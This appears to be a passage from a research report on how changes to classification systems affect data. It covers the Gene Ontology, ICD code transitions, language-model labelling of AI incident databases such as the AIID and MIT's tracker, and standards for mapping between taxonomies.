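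Each policy reflects how serious it would be to miss a record. A researcher can try another heading if a search misses an old article on abdominal fat, but a drug company that misses an old case of liver failure may not notice that its product is dangerous.

### How changes affect research findings

*Monitoring changes in the Gene Ontology and their impact on genomic data analysis* (2018) is the largest test of how newer versions of the Gene Ontology change the results of old analyses. Jacobson, Sedeño-Cortés and Pavlidis took 2,573 lists of human genes from published experiments and ran an enrichment analysis on each to find its unusually common terms. They did this twice, first with the ontology and annotations from around the date of publication and then with those from January 2018.

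They compared the two results for each list using the Jaccard index, which is the number of terms that appear in both results divided by the number that appear in either. The index is 1 if the results are identical and 0 if they share no terms. They also compared results from unrelated experiments to see how much overlap chance alone would produce. They called a result significantly stable if its two versions were more alike than 95 per cent of these unrelated pairs.

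| Age of the gene list | Number of lists | Significantly stable |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 years | 640 | 71% |
| 10 to 12 years | 960 | 55% |
| 12 to 16 years | 973 | 38% |
| All | 2,573 | 53% |

"Stable" overstates how consistent some of these results are. An index as low as 0.01 could pass the test, because unrelated experiments usually have even less in common. The scores are low partly because the average number of significant terms per list rose from 21 to 110. Even if all 21 original terms had remained among the 110, the index would have been only 0.19.

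Jacobson and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which gene lists would give stable results. Results for lists of heavily annotated genes tended to be slightly less stable, perhaps because curators revise those genes' annotations more often. The researchers therefore built GOtrack, a website where biologists can see how the results for their own gene lists have changed over the years.

A smaller study by Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018), *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology and its annotations*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They analysed 104 sets of genes linked to 92 diseases, using yearly versions of the ontology from 2004 to 2015, and compared the results with those from March 2015. Like Jacobson and colleagues, they used the Jaccard index, but they did not include a comparison with unrelated experiments, which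 partly explains why their results look worse.

Their most useful test varied the vocabulary and the annotations separately. With recent annotations and the 2004 ontology, the median index was 0.27. With the recent ontology and annotations from 2010 or earlier, it was between 0.04 and 0.1. Old annotations therefore made a bigger difference than an old vocabulary. A steward who improves the terms without updating existing records may gain very little.

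Biologists have known since 1981 that the body responds to influenza by producing interferon-gamma, a signalling protein. But the Gene Ontology had no term for "response to interferon-gamma" until March 2008, and by 2011 only 15 human genes had that label. Just two of them were among the 967 genes that Tomczak and colleagues had linked to influenza, too few for the analysis to detect the response. In 2012 the number of labelled genes rose to 87, and the analysis detected the response.

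In this case the results changed because the annotations had improved. A researcher who used the 2004 version would have found four significant terms for influenza, none of them about the immune system. The 2015 version gave 112. The two results had little in common, but continuing to use the 2004 version for the sake of consistency would be a mistake.

Tomczak and colleagues measured whether results stayed the same, not whether they became more accurate. Results can change because of real discoveries, corrected mistakes, or curators' choices about how to organise the vocabulary, so low consistency is not an error rate.

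Earlier studies disagreed as well. *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* (Pitarch, Chagoyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2012 study that found results surprisingly stable if closely related terms counted as matches. Tomczak and colleagues object that the 2012 study used only two experimental datasets and covered a shorter period. A 2013 study tested whether the analysis could recover biology that experts already expected to find, and performance improved over time. It covered only the parts of the ontology relevant to its test data, but it is better evidence of improvement than a measure of overlap.

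Some changes are plainly not improvements. Jacobson and colleagues traced the history of the label "apoptosis", a form of cell death, on a gene for a heart-muscle protein. An automatic process repeatedly added and removed the label in 2007 and 2008. The label then stayed for more than nine years, backed by a curator's review, until the consortium removed it in December 2017. A researcher's results could have depended on the month they downloaded the data.

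Users can also miss improvements that curators have already made. DAVID, a popular program for enrichment analysis, went nearly seven years without updating its annotations. Researchers had cited it more than 32,000 times by May 2018, and Jacobson and colleagues were struck by how little outcry there was. An influenza researcher who ran an enrichment analysis in 2015 with annotations from 2009 would have missed the interferon response, even though curators had added the missing labels three years earlier.

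Wrong labels can spread if nobody checks them. Caspi and colleagues describe a group of enzymes that release urea but that almost every database listed as releasing ammonia. The mistake carried over into many research projects. Caspi and colleagues also cite a finding from June 2026 that more than 300 papers had used the wrong antibodies because of confusion over protein names.

Curators changed the stated function of about 13 per cent of proteins in the ten genomes that Caspi and colleagues studied. If the same share of proteins in an unchecked genome have wrong or incomplete labels, a researcher who picks ten proteins at random has about a 77 per cent chance of including at least one with such a label. This estimate assumes the errors are independent, and some of the changes only made a vague label more specific. Still, a modest error rate per record can affect most studies that use several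 records.

Tomczak and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their gene lists and name the release they used, so that anyone can repeat the analysis later. The experimental data don't go out of date the way the labels do, so reanalysing an old experiment may yield new findings with little extra work.

### Adjusting totals without relabelling every record

Statisticians who only need comparable totals can avoid most of this work by double coding. They classify one set of records under both the old and new systems, then measure how much each category grows or shrinks.

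The best-known example involves causes of death. In 1999 the United States switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, ICD-9 to ICD-10. The National Center for Health Statistics, the government agency that compiles the figures, had classified deaths from 1996 under both revisions. For each cause it calculated a comparability ratio:

Comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 ÷ deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

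A ratio of 1 means that the change did not affect the total. For influenza and pneumonia the ratio was about 0.698, so the new system assigned roughly 30 per cent fewer deaths to them. The number fell because, under the new rules, coders more often treated pneumonia as a complication of another illness on the death certificate and counted the death under that illness.

The published totals fell from 91,871 deaths in 1998 to 63,730 in 1999, an apparent drop of 31 per cent. Multiplying the 1998 figure by 0.698 gives about 64,130, an estimate of what the total would have been under ICD-10. On that basis, deaths fell by only about 0.6 per cent.

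Double coding can also save money when a steward reviews records by hand. Suppose a steward narrows the definition of a term with 10,000 records, and each review costs $10. Reviewing them all would cost $100,000, but reviewing a random sample of 500 would cost $5,000. If 350 of the 500 still fit the narrower definition, the steward can estimate that about 70 per cent of the old records do, give or take four percentage points. If the new definition also covers records filed under other terms, the steward has to sample those as well.

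A ratio can become less accurate with time. The pneumonia ratio reflects how doctors filled in death certificates in 1996 and which other illnesses their patients had. It would be less reliable for deaths in 1980, or for a group such as children, whose illnesses differ from those of the whole population. A ratio close to 1 can also be misleading, because a category may lose many deaths to other categories and gain a similar number from them.

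A ratio also can't show which individual records changed category. A researcher could use 0.698 to adjust the national total for 1998, but somebody would have to recode the death certificates before the researcher could study the patients who died of pneumonia under the new definition.

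## How much of the AI incident record would need relabelling, and can language models do it?

Most incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) need labelling for the first time rather than relabelling. Human annotators have applied each taxonomy to less than a fifth of them. Language models have already applied MIT's taxonomies to almost all of them, and could do so again for a few hundred dollars. In a small test, the best model's labels matched the experts' labels about as well as the experts' labels matched each other. But the experts often disagreed, and a model's labels can change when someone replaces the model or edits its instructions.

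### How many incidents have labels

Atherton reported that the AIID's incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, after editors added 148 incidents in three months. The table uses 1618 as the size of the database.

| Labels | Incidents | Share of 1,618 | Annotator | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, first edition | 100 | 6% | Students | Replaced by the second edition |
| CSET, second edition | 214 in 2024 | 13% | Two CSET annotators | Stopped in June 2024 |
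| GMF | 188 in 2024 | 12% | Experts | Unclear |
| MIT, in the AIID | 988 in July 2026 | 61% | Language model | Probably one batch in 2025 |
| MIT, in the AI Incident Tracker | 1,600 in November 2026 | 99% | Language model | Continuing |

Human labelling has fallen behind as the AI Incident Database (AIID) has grown. When Paeth and colleagues counted the CSET and GMF labels in 2024, each set covered roughly a quarter of the incidents, and the database has more than doubled since. CSET says it has labelled nearly 300 incidents, but some of those labels probably never reached the AIID. The AIID's chart of CSET sectors had only 268 entries in August 2026, and one incident can have several entries.

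Sidhu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nobody had applied any of the AIID's taxonomies across the full database. This is still true of the labels inside the AIID, but not of MIT's tracker, a separate website. According to *Incident Tracker* (2025), a note on the tracker's June 2025 update, the tool had classified every incident up to number 1116, the latest at the time. The MIT AI Risk Initiative gave the total as 1,600 in November 2026. AIID editors had probably added well over 100 incidents since July, so the tracker was a few months behind.

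The AIAAIC Repository has relied on people to label its reports. In a master's dissertation, *Applying Large language models to capture impact assessment from AI incident reports*, O'Callaghan (2024) described manual annotation as the standard method and tried using models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 to label the repository's reports with terms from AIRO, the AI risk ontology.

The OECD's monitor uses language models at every stage, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. GPT-4o mini discards news events that seem unrelated to AI harm, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article about an event separately, and the event gets the label that most of its articles received. If two of an incident's three articles describe only a hazard, the event is relabelled as a hazard. o3-mini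 then reads three articles from different outlets and records the type of harm, its severity, the country and the people affected.

The OECD introduced this method in November 2024 and is using it to relabel earlier records, which were produced with older techniques. Until it finishes, an apparent change in incidents or hazards on a chart that spans November 2024 may be due to the new method. The OECD listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in September 2026, and the total has since grown by roughly 30 a day. At 20 minutes each, labelling the new entries by hand would take ten hours a day.

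The AIID's basic tags, which are separate from its taxonomies, have gaps too. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, expanded the vocabulary for the systems and interests involved in an incident, adding tags such as AI coding assistants, AI agents and harm to privacy. Editors updating an old record should add these tags when the evidence is readily available, but they do not have to research which systems were involved. A count of incidents involving coding assistants could therefore rise partly because editors now have a tag for them, as happened with "Abdominal Fat" in medical indexing. Atherton and McGregor warn that counts may change after a clean-up, and advise anyone auditing an export to record its date.

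### How often people agree

Judging a model's labels requires human labels to compare them with, and people often disagree about AI incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two experts independently read the reports on 10 incidents. They classified each incident using MIT's causal taxonomy, domains and subdomains, chose a risk level under the EU AI Act, and rated the severity of ten types of harm.

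For the ratings that have a natural order, the researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

Kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The kappa score weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 1 against a 2. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and random guessing gives about 0. Agreement between the experts was 0.56 on EU risk levels and 0.31 on severity, which statisticians conventionally call "moderate" and "fair" respectively.

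The severity score suggests that the experts often differed on the harms that had occurred, but they may still have agreed on most ratings. Few incidents cause all ten types of harm, so both experts probably rated many types "negligible", and agreeing on such a common answer does little to raise kappa.

CSET has much more evidence, which nobody seems to have analysed. The AI Incident Database keeps individual CSET annotators' records, with nearly 60 fields each, alongside the final labels. A researcher could compare two annotators' records to measure agreement on up to 214 incidents, over twenty times as many as in MIT's pilot. The form also has two questions about whether the incident involved an AI system, one for tangible harm and one for intangible harm. If annotators answered them separately, a researcher could check whether each annotator was consistent.

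Some disagreements come from missing facts, so better definitions cannot settle them. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that an editor cannot get, such as the design of a company's model, from facts that nobody can recover, such as the contents of deleted logs. Even if the law required companies to report incidents, facts of the second kind would still be missing. Causation is uncertain too, because an editor has to judge whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues advise editors to record the uncertainty and carry on, as aviation investigators do.

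CSET's annotators can answer "maybe" or "unclear", but the standard of proof varies by field. They may record discrimination only if there is clear evidence of it, but they may record a type of input data that no report mentions, as long as it probably contributed to the harm.

MIT's labels in the AI Incident Database seldom record doubt. The causal taxonomy has an "Other" option that covers unclear cases, but only 12 of 988 incidents have that label for intent, and only 8 have it for the main cause. News reports can hardly be that clear about people's intentions, so the model probably chose the likelier answer in many cases where a careful person would have expressed doubt.

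### How MIT's tracker classifies an incident

Mylius designed the tracker to send a language model two requests for each incident. The first contains all the AIID's reports on the incident. The model summarises them, identifies the harms and assigns the MIT domain, subdomain and causal labels. In response to the second request, the model rates the severity of each harm.

The second request contains only a structured list of harms, not the original reports, because Mylius found that commentary in the reports led to wrong ratings. An angry opinion column, for example, could make a minor harm look severe. However, mistakes in the first request carry over to the second, so if the model overlooks an injury, it can't rate it later.

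The tool also assigns a risk level under the EU AI Act and estimates whether the reports contained enough information for a reliable classification. It stores a short justification for each decision, so a reviewer can find any errors in the reasoning. The June 2025 update added a list of ambiguities and alternative interpretations for each incident, which helps people decide which incidents to check. The company Arcola AI now runs the tool.

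In spot checks in April 2025, Mylius found that the severity ratings of about 20 per cent of incidents differed from a human's by one or two points. Ratings for countable harms, such as deaths or money lost, were more reliable than those that depend on the wording of a report. But the tracker used a scale of 0 to 10 until June 2025, when it switched to 1 to 5. A two-point error is much larger on the new scale, so the 20 per cent figure is weak evidence of how accurate the current ratings are.

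The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that language models sometimes invent details. They also tend to give most incidents similar ratings instead of using the whole scale.

### How models compare with experts

Chen and colleagues had already prompted language models to classify incidents in the AIID, and stressed the need to validate the results against human judgement. MIT's pilot did this for eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time. The two experts discussed their disagreements and agreed on a label for each incident, and the researchers compared the models' answers with those labels.

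Several models agreed with the consensus on severity, domains and causes at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. The strongest models fell slightly short on subdomains, but the gap was too small to matter in a sample of 10. The models did much worse on EU risk levels, where four of the eight had a kappa below zero, which is worse than random guessing.

The researchers then asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the models' reasoning about the risk levels and suggest improvements to their prompt. It proposed five clarifications. With these added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on all five classifications.

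This result is promising, but the researchers used the same 10 incidents to improve the prompt and to test it, so the clarifications may fit those incidents better than the other 1,600. The sample is also tiny. If a model matched the experts on 8 of the 10 incidents, its true rate of agreement could easily be between about 50 and 95 per cent.

The human baseline is also easier to beat than it sounds, because it measures how often the experts agreed with each other, while the models were scored on how often they agreed with the experts' consensus. Suppose two experts choose the same domain for 6 of 10 incidents, and each concedes two of the other four. Each expert then matches the consensus on 8 incidents. A model that matches it on 7 beats the baseline of 6 but does worse than either expert.

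The tracker's website could give visitors too favourable an impression of the tool. The MIT AI Risk Initiative states on one page that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but on the main page that nobody has completed a systematic validation study. That standard of agreement is low for severity. Opus 4.6 achieved the pilot's best result with a new prompt, but the tracker still used Sonnet 4 in June 2026.

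MIT plans a study with more incidents and reviewers. It may also have the model score the relevance of all seven domains instead of choosing a single category. That would suit incidents that belong under both misuse and misinformation.

### What relabelling would cost

The amount of work depends on which labels change. If MIT split subdomain 4.3, "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", somebody would have to review the 193 AIID incidents under it. If the AIID added the missing subdomain for multi-agent risks, any of the 988 classified incidents might need the new label. Applying CSET's second edition to the whole database would mean annotating about 1,400 incidents that have never had its labels.

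The estimates below are for applying one modest set of labels, such as MIT's, to all 1,618 incidents. They rest on these assumptions:

- Each incident has 4.2 reports. McGregor counted 6,173 reports in May 2026, when there were about 1,470 incidents.
- A person takes 5.5 to 20 minutes per report and earns $30 an hour, as in the biomedical estimates.
- Two people label each incident independently.
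- The model receives two requests per incident, each with 5,000 tokens of instructions, and writes 1,000 tokens in reply to each. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of a word.
- A report has 1,000 words.
- The model costs $5 per million tokens it reads and $25 per million it writes.

| Method | Hours of human work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two people label everything | 1,250 to 4,530 | $37,000 to $136,000 |
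| A model labels everything | None | About $200 |
| A model labels everything and two people label a sample of 300 | 230 to 840 | $7,000 to $25,000 |

The assumptions about tokens and prices hardly affect the total cost, because the model would cost only about $1,000 even at five times the estimate. Human time matters much more. Using CSET's form, which has dozens of fields, would probably cost more than the top of the range. The estimates also leave out training, writing the prompt and resolving disagreements between reviewers.

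On the same assumptions, one person could review the 193 fraud incidents for about $2,200 to $8,100. A university project could afford that, but perhaps the AIID could not. McGregor included labelling in his appeal for funds.

A random sample of 300 incidents is large enough to estimate how often the model matches the human labels overall. If it matches them on 80 per cent of the sample, its true rate is probably within 4.5 percentage points of that. Estimates for rare categories would be much less precise. MIT's domains for human-computer interaction and for socioeconomic and environmental harms together have only about 40 of the 988 labelled incidents, so a sample of 300 would include about 12. Reviewers should add more incidents from such categories and weight the results accordingly.

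Sometimes a language model can answer a question without anyone relabelling the database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes a program that takes a precise question and has a language model search the AIID for matches. The program reports incidents that meet every condition separately from those that meet only some. If the question is about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, a similar death of an adult would be a partial match.

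The program also estimates how many cases of harm each record describes. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* gives estimates for chatbots and self-harm in the United States of two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 figure comes from only 12 records. Three of these, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users, describe many people at once and presumably account for almost the whole total. Anyone using this method should therefore read the matching records before quoting the number.

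### When a new model changes the labels

Labels can drift even if nobody edits the taxonomy, because a new model or prompt may apply the same definitions differently. Human annotators also change their habits, but usually one person at a time, whereas switching models can affect the labels of all new incidents at once.

The tracker's results for the EU AI Act may already show this. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's earlier results put 35 per cent of incidents in the high-risk category and 3 per cent in the unacceptable category, while the MIT AI Risk Repository's newer overview gives 26 and 5 per cent. The database grew in the meantime, which could explain part of the difference. But if the old labels had stayed the same, the database would have had to grow by about a third to lower the high-risk share this much, even if none of the new incidents were high-risk. A change in the model or prompt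 seems a more likely cause, especially since the pilot found that models performed worst on these risk levels.

MIT's labels also exist in two versions. The AIID's 988 labels probably date from early 2025, and the tracker reclassified all its incidents that June with a revised tool. About 42 per cent of labelled incidents are marked as intentional in the AIID, compared with about half in the tracker. The difference may be due to newer incidents, many of which involve deepfake scams. But the same incident could also have different labels on the two websites, even though both present them as the MIT taxonomy.

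A single model can give different answers to the same question. The pilot ran each model three times on every incident. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 94 per cent on average, while Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, averaged 69 per cent. At those rates, about 100 of 1,600 incidents would get inconsistent labels from Opus 4.6 in each taxonomy, and about 500 from Haiku 4.5. This random variation mostly affects individual records, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in the totals, but switching to a new model can shift thousands of labels in the same direction.

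Databases can make such shifts visible by storing the exact model, the prompt, the taxonomy release and the date with each label. A description such as Mylius's "latest version of Claude Sonnet" is not precise enough. Using a model whose weights anyone can download, such as Kimi K2.5, which was one of the two strongest in MIT's pilot, also helps because researchers can archive a copy and run the same annotator years later. A company can withdraw a model available only through its own service.

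A database's maintainers can use a fixed set of human-labelled incidents to test each new model before adopting it. MIT plans to hold back some of its human-labelled incidents for this purpose. It should not use them to improve the prompt, or the test will become too easy. The labels should also stay private, because developers train models on text from the web, which could then include the answers. If the taxonomy changes, people will have to relabel the test set before using it again.

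When a database adopts a new model, it should relabel every incident at once. The tracker did this in June 2025, and MIT plans to do it again with a better model and prompt. Each relabelling costs about $200, so there is little reason to mix labels from the old and new models. But relabelling changes figures that people have already cited, so the database needs to archive the old labels.

A researcher with both sets of labels can calculate a comparability ratio for each category, as US statisticians did for causes of death, and can see which records changed labels.

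Relabelling everything makes the labels consistent, but not necessarily correct. If a model always mistakes political satire for disinformation, its count of disinformation incidents will be too high every year, and the trend will also be wrong if satire becomes more common. Researchers can detect such an error only by checking the model's labels against the human-labelled incidents.

### Language models in the Gene Ontology

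The Gene Ontology Consortium has been more cautious with language models than the AI incident databases have. Aleksander and colleagues describe an evaluation in which models drafted new terms for the Gene Ontology and several other ontologies. The tool, DRAGON-AI, gives the model similar existing terms before it drafts each new one. Some of its definitions were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed the errors.

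Anyone checking a model's incident labels should expect the same problem. A student may accept a well-argued label, while a lawyer might notice that it is based on a misreading of the EU AI Act. Reviewers should therefore know the subject and choose their own label before they see the model's, as the experts in MIT's pilot did.

The models in that evaluation are now old. The consortium has since built an agent to help its editors research and write terms. An agent is a system that plans a task and uses software tools to carry it out, and this one combines a language model with ROBOT, a program that checks an ontology for errors. ROBOT can catch a broken link or a logical contradiction, but a definition can pass its checks and still be scientifically wrong. The consortium was still evaluating the agent in December 2025.

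The consortium is stricter about annotations. It does not accept protein functions that new AI tools predict from sequences, because the predictions are not yet precise enough. It also recommends established statistical methods over language models for interpreting lists of genes.

The ban on predictions is weaker evidence against using models for AI incidents than it may seem. Predicting what an unstudied protein does means inferring something nobody has observed. Classifying incidents for MIT's tracker is easier, because journalists have already described the events. A closer comparison is the US National Library of Medicine, which uses software to assign subject headings to articles.

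The Gene Ontology includes annotations from older automatic methods and gives them evidence codes that show where they came from. The code IEA, for instance, marks an annotation that software inferred. The AIID's "Machine-Classified" mark serves the same purpose for MIT's labels. Biologists can exclude every automatic annotation and still use those based on experiments, but researchers can't do the same with the AIID's MIT taxonomy, because all its labels are machine-made.

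## Can mappings between taxonomies replace a shared one?

A mapping records how a term in one taxonomy corresponds to a term in another, so two databases can exchange data while keeping their own labels. Mappings are a good substitute for a shared taxonomy when people want to search several databases at once. They work less well for counting, because a total for one term is valid for the other only if both terms cover the same incidents. When American doctors switched to new diagnosis codes in 2015, only about a third of the old codes used in internal medicine had an exact equivalent.

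### What a mapping records

Many mappings are two-column tables that pair terms from one taxonomy with terms from another. In *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)*, Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues (2022) point out that readers of such a table cannot tell whether two terms are equivalent or only related, or whether an expert or a program matched them. If a term has no match, readers also cannot tell whether someone looked for one and rejected the candidates or nobody looked.

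The SSSOM standard adds columns for this information. Each row gives the two terms, the relation between them and the grounds for the match, such as an expert's judgement or similar names. It can also include the mapping's author and reviewers, a confidence score from 0 to 1, and the release of each taxonomy the author used. Readers can then tell whether a mapping is older than a term that a taxonomy has added.

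For each pair of terms, SSSOM requires only the relation between them and the grounds for it. The mapping's author and the releases of the two taxonomies are optional, so a file can meet the standard and still leave readers unable to tell whether it is out of date. The standard also has a value for "no term found", which lets readers tell when someone looked for a match and found none, rather than overlooking the term.

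Matentzoglu and colleagues recommend several vocabularies for stating the relation between two mapped terms, including SKOS, a web standard for describing taxonomies. SKOS has five mapping relations. The last column below shows what each implies for totals, assuming annotators have applied both terms consistently to the same set of records.

| Relation of A to B | Meaning | Example | What A's total shows about B's |
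|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A and B are interchangeable for most searches | "Gala" and "Gala apple" | They should be about equal |
| Close match | A and B are interchangeable for some searches | "Love" and "adoration" | They may be similar |
| Broad match | B is broader than A | "Braeburn" and "apple" | B's is at least as large |
| Narrow match | B is narrower than A | "Apple" and "Red Delicious" | B's is no larger |
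| Related match | A and B are connected in some other way | "Apple" and "orchard" | Nothing |

W3C's *SKOS Reference* defines an exact match between two terms as a high degree of confidence that people can use either one across a wide range of searches. Two terms could meet that definition and still differ on a few borderline records, so even an exact match doesn't guarantee statisticians the same counts. Formal ontologies have a stricter relation, "equivalent class", which means the two terms cover exactly the same things.

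Exact match is also the only one of the five relations that SKOS allows software to chain. If A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, then A exactly matches C. Close matches can't be chained like this, because small differences can add up.

Matentzoglu and colleagues found an example in OxO, a European service that links terms through intermediate mappings. They started from "free limb" in an anatomy ontology. The term "limb" was one step away and was a good match. The results two steps away included "extremities", which usually means hands or feet, and a term that its editors had retired. OxO stored the links as plain cross-references, so it could not distinguish exact matches from loose ones.

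An author can also record that two terms do *not* match, which saves others from considering the same pair again. But SSSOM puts the "not" in a separate column, so a program that ignores this column would treat every rejected match as a real one.

### Large mapped resources in biomedicine

The US National Library of Medicine began the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) in 1986, when several medical vocabularies were already in wide use. *Benchmarking Ontologies* (Yao, Divoli and colleagues, 2011) describes its purpose as linking those vocabularies so that people could find and combine information. By 2022 it covered 214 vocabularies, all of which could keep their own terms. The library connects them using both software and manual work.

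However, the UMLS cannot map a concept to a vocabulary that has no equivalent. Yao and colleagues compared four common medical vocabularies and found that they shared few concepts.

Mondo, the disease ontology, is stricter about its mappings. It links its terms to those in several other disease vocabularies, and its editors ensure that no outside term maps to more than one Mondo term. A single diagnosis from another vocabulary therefore cannot become two different diseases when converted to Mondo. Software helps by taking a list of possible matches, each with a probability, and calculating which combination is most likely to be correct. Mondo publishes the mappings as SSSOM tables with its releases.

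*Mapping of UK Biobank clinical codes* shows what can happen without such a rule. UK Biobank, a large health study, holds records from hospitals and family doctors, which use different codes. Researchers converted the family doctors' codes automatically and found 21,173 patients with rare disorders of amino-acid metabolism, compared with 28 in the hospital records.

Most of the extra patients had osteoarthritis. The conversion table listed several possible matches for two osteoarthritis codes, one of which was a metabolic disorder, and the software accepted them all. Once the researchers removed the wrong matches, the number fell to 51. The automatic mapping was perfect or nearly perfect for 64.5 per cent of terms, so a user who checked a few at random could easily have missed the problem.

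### The tables that linked ICD-9 and ICD-10

In October 2015, American doctors and hospitals switched from ICD-9-CM, the US version of ICD-9, to ICD-10-CM for recording diagnoses. The number of codes rose from about 14,500 to about 70,000. Two federal agencies published conversion tables, the General Equivalence Mappings, with one file for each direction.

CDC's guide to the tables, *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018), warns that they "are not crosswalks". A code often has several possible translations, and the user has to choose. Markers in each row show whether the match is approximate, whether the code has no match, and whether it takes several codes together to express the same meaning. "Severe sepsis with septic shock", for example, is one code in ICD-10-CM but needs two in ICD-9-CM.

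Some codes are hard to translate because the two systems divide the same subject differently. For bleeding in pregnancy, ICD-10-CM records the trimester, while ICD-9-CM records whether the patient had given birth. Neither can be worked out from the other. In other cases the older system has more detail. ICD-9-CM has seven codes for a first tuberculosis infection, depending on how the laboratory confirmed it, while ICD-10-CM has only one.

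Codes for "other" conditions often match only approximately across taxonomies, even when their names are almost the same, because the meaning of each code depends on which other codes its taxonomy contains. The same is true of the "not elsewhere classified" terms that Cimino discusses.

Caskey, Abutahoun and colleagues (2018), in *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification*, used the tables to classify the codes that internal medicine specialists had submitted to Illinois Medicaid, a public health insurance programme.

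| How the old code translates | Codes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One equivalent new code | 819 | 34% |
| One old code becomes several new ones | 644 | 26% |
| Several old codes become one new one | 300 | 12% |
| Convoluted, with complex links in both directions | 616 | 25% |
| No translation | 50 | 2% |

These figures add up to 2,429 codes, but the paper's text gives 3,191. With either total, most codes had no simple one-to-one equivalent. Fewer than 10 per cent of haematology codes were convoluted, compared with more than 60 per cent of obstetrics codes.

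Doctors also disagreed about whether the official translations were right. At least two doctors independently judged the translation of each of 295 frequently used codes, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.55 before they discussed their differences. They eventually decided that 43 per cent of the translations lost information, created confusing overlaps or changed the clinical meaning.

Other conversions give different figures, partly because researchers count different things:

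- In *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10*, 55 per cent of the codes for medical procedures in an Illinois dataset were convoluted and 5 per cent had no match.
- *Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision of the International Classification* found a single corresponding ICD-11 code for 24,792 ICD-10-CM codes, several for 3,453 and none for 927.
- *A unidirectional mapping of ICD-8 to ICD-10 codes* describes a Danish table that researchers made by hand. They gave 59.4 per cent of the matches one of the two best scores and 3.9 per cent the worst.

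The ICD-11 result looks much better than the others, with about 85 per cent of codes having one counterpart, but that counterpart may not mean the same thing. For example, ICD-10-CM has separate codes for yeast infections of the bladder and of the penis, but both can only be translated to the same broad ICD-9-CM code for "other" sites.

The Danish researchers had the most trouble with mental disorders, pregnancy, newborns and social influences on health. Infections and cancers were among the easiest. AI harms such as discrimination and loss of autonomy are probably more like mental disorders than infections, because people disagree about their boundaries.

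Gaps in the tables can also create false trends. Caskey and colleagues report that converting ICD-9-CM codes forward produces only 24 per cent of the codes in ICD-10-CM. If a researcher converted records from before 2015 and combined them with later ones, most of the new codes would be missing until October 2015 and could then appear suddenly, like "Covert surveillance" in the invented privacy example.

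A table of matching codes does not show how many patients move from one category to another. A study described in the narrative review found that, after the switch, recorded cases of heart-rhythm disorders among Medicare hospital patients fell abruptly by 8.9 per cent and those of psychoses rose by 10.9 per cent. Measuring such jumps requires double coding, which statisticians used for causes of death.

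The right translation also depends on its purpose. A researcher looking for every patient with a disease may need all the possible codes, while a payment system needs a single answer for each claim, even if the choice is somewhat arbitrary. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, made a separate one-to-one table for payments because other parts of the industry asked for one.

### What the AI cross-references record

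The main efforts to connect AI taxonomies deal with possible risks rather than past incidents. Eticas, which audits AI systems, has linked its taxonomy to fourteen other frameworks. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* counts 10 broad risks, 21 sub-groups and 70 narrower categories in the Eticas taxonomy. Eticas gives each concept a permanent web address and numbers its releases. It published version 1.4.0 in 2026.

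The public version of the links shows that two concepts are connected, who published the connection and which version of the Eticas taxonomy it belongs to, but not whether the match is exact or loose. Eticas keeps the type of match in an internal edition, together with the citations for individual mappings, the narrowest categories and any retired concepts. The type of match matters because Eticas intends some of the links to help auditors show that a company has met specific obligations, and a company that has dealt with a *related* risk may not have met the obligation.

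Researchers at MIT connected 74 frameworks less directly, by assigning the frameworks' 1,725 risks to categories in MIT's own taxonomies. The result works like a set of mappings that all use the relation "belongs to". MIT is responsible for every assignment and gives each release a number, so readers can identify an assignment's author and version more precisely than the relation it expresses.

Sharing an MIT category is weak evidence that two risks are the same, because each of the 24 subdomains contains about 72 risks on average. The grouping helps a reader find material on fraud, for example, across different frameworks, but it does not show in which frameworks "fraud" means the same thing.

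IBM's AI Risk Atlas groups risks by whether they arise in training data, when someone uses the model, in its output, in AI agents or outside the technology. MIT's domains mostly describe the subject of the risk, so IBM's broad groups could match them only loosely, though individual risks might match closely. IBM and Eticas publish their taxonomies in formats designed for software, while MIT uses spreadsheets. The software formats make links easier to process, but somebody still has to decide how the linked categories are related and record the link's author and the taxonomy releases it covers.

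### Translating five incidents

CSET's category "physical injury" covers everything from scraped skin to death. AIAAIC's closest harm type, "physical harm", also covers damage to property, so the relation is a broad match. MIT's domain taxonomy has no term for injury, so an author could record subdomain 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", as a related match or, more cautiously, "no term found".

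| Part of the mapping | CSET to AIAAIC | CSET to MIT |
|---|---|---|
| First term | Physical injury | Physical injury |
| Relation | Broad match | Related match |
| Second term | Physical harm | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness |
| Grounds | AIAAIC's type also covers property | Some failures cause injuries |
| Author | Name of the person who compared the terms | Name of the person who compared the terms |
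| CSET release | Second edition, guide of 25 July 2023 | Second edition, guide of 25 July 2023 |
| Other release | Taxonomy published in 2024 | Version 4, December 2025 |

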